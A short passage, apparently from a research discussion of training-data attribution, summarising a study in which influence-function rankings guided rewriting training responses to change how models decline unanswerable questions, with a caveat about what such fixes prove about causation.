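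*From Reweighting to Rewriting* gives some evidence that rankings can help with such repairs even when deletion fails. It used influence functions to find examples related to whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Across four models, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their responses changed the behaviour much more than either of these did, and more than rewriting randomly chosen examples.

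This and the results on Gemini suggest that a ranking may be more useful for deciding which examples to give better responses than for deciding which to delete. But a new response teaches the model something the old one did not, so fixing a failure this way is weak evidence that the original example caused it.
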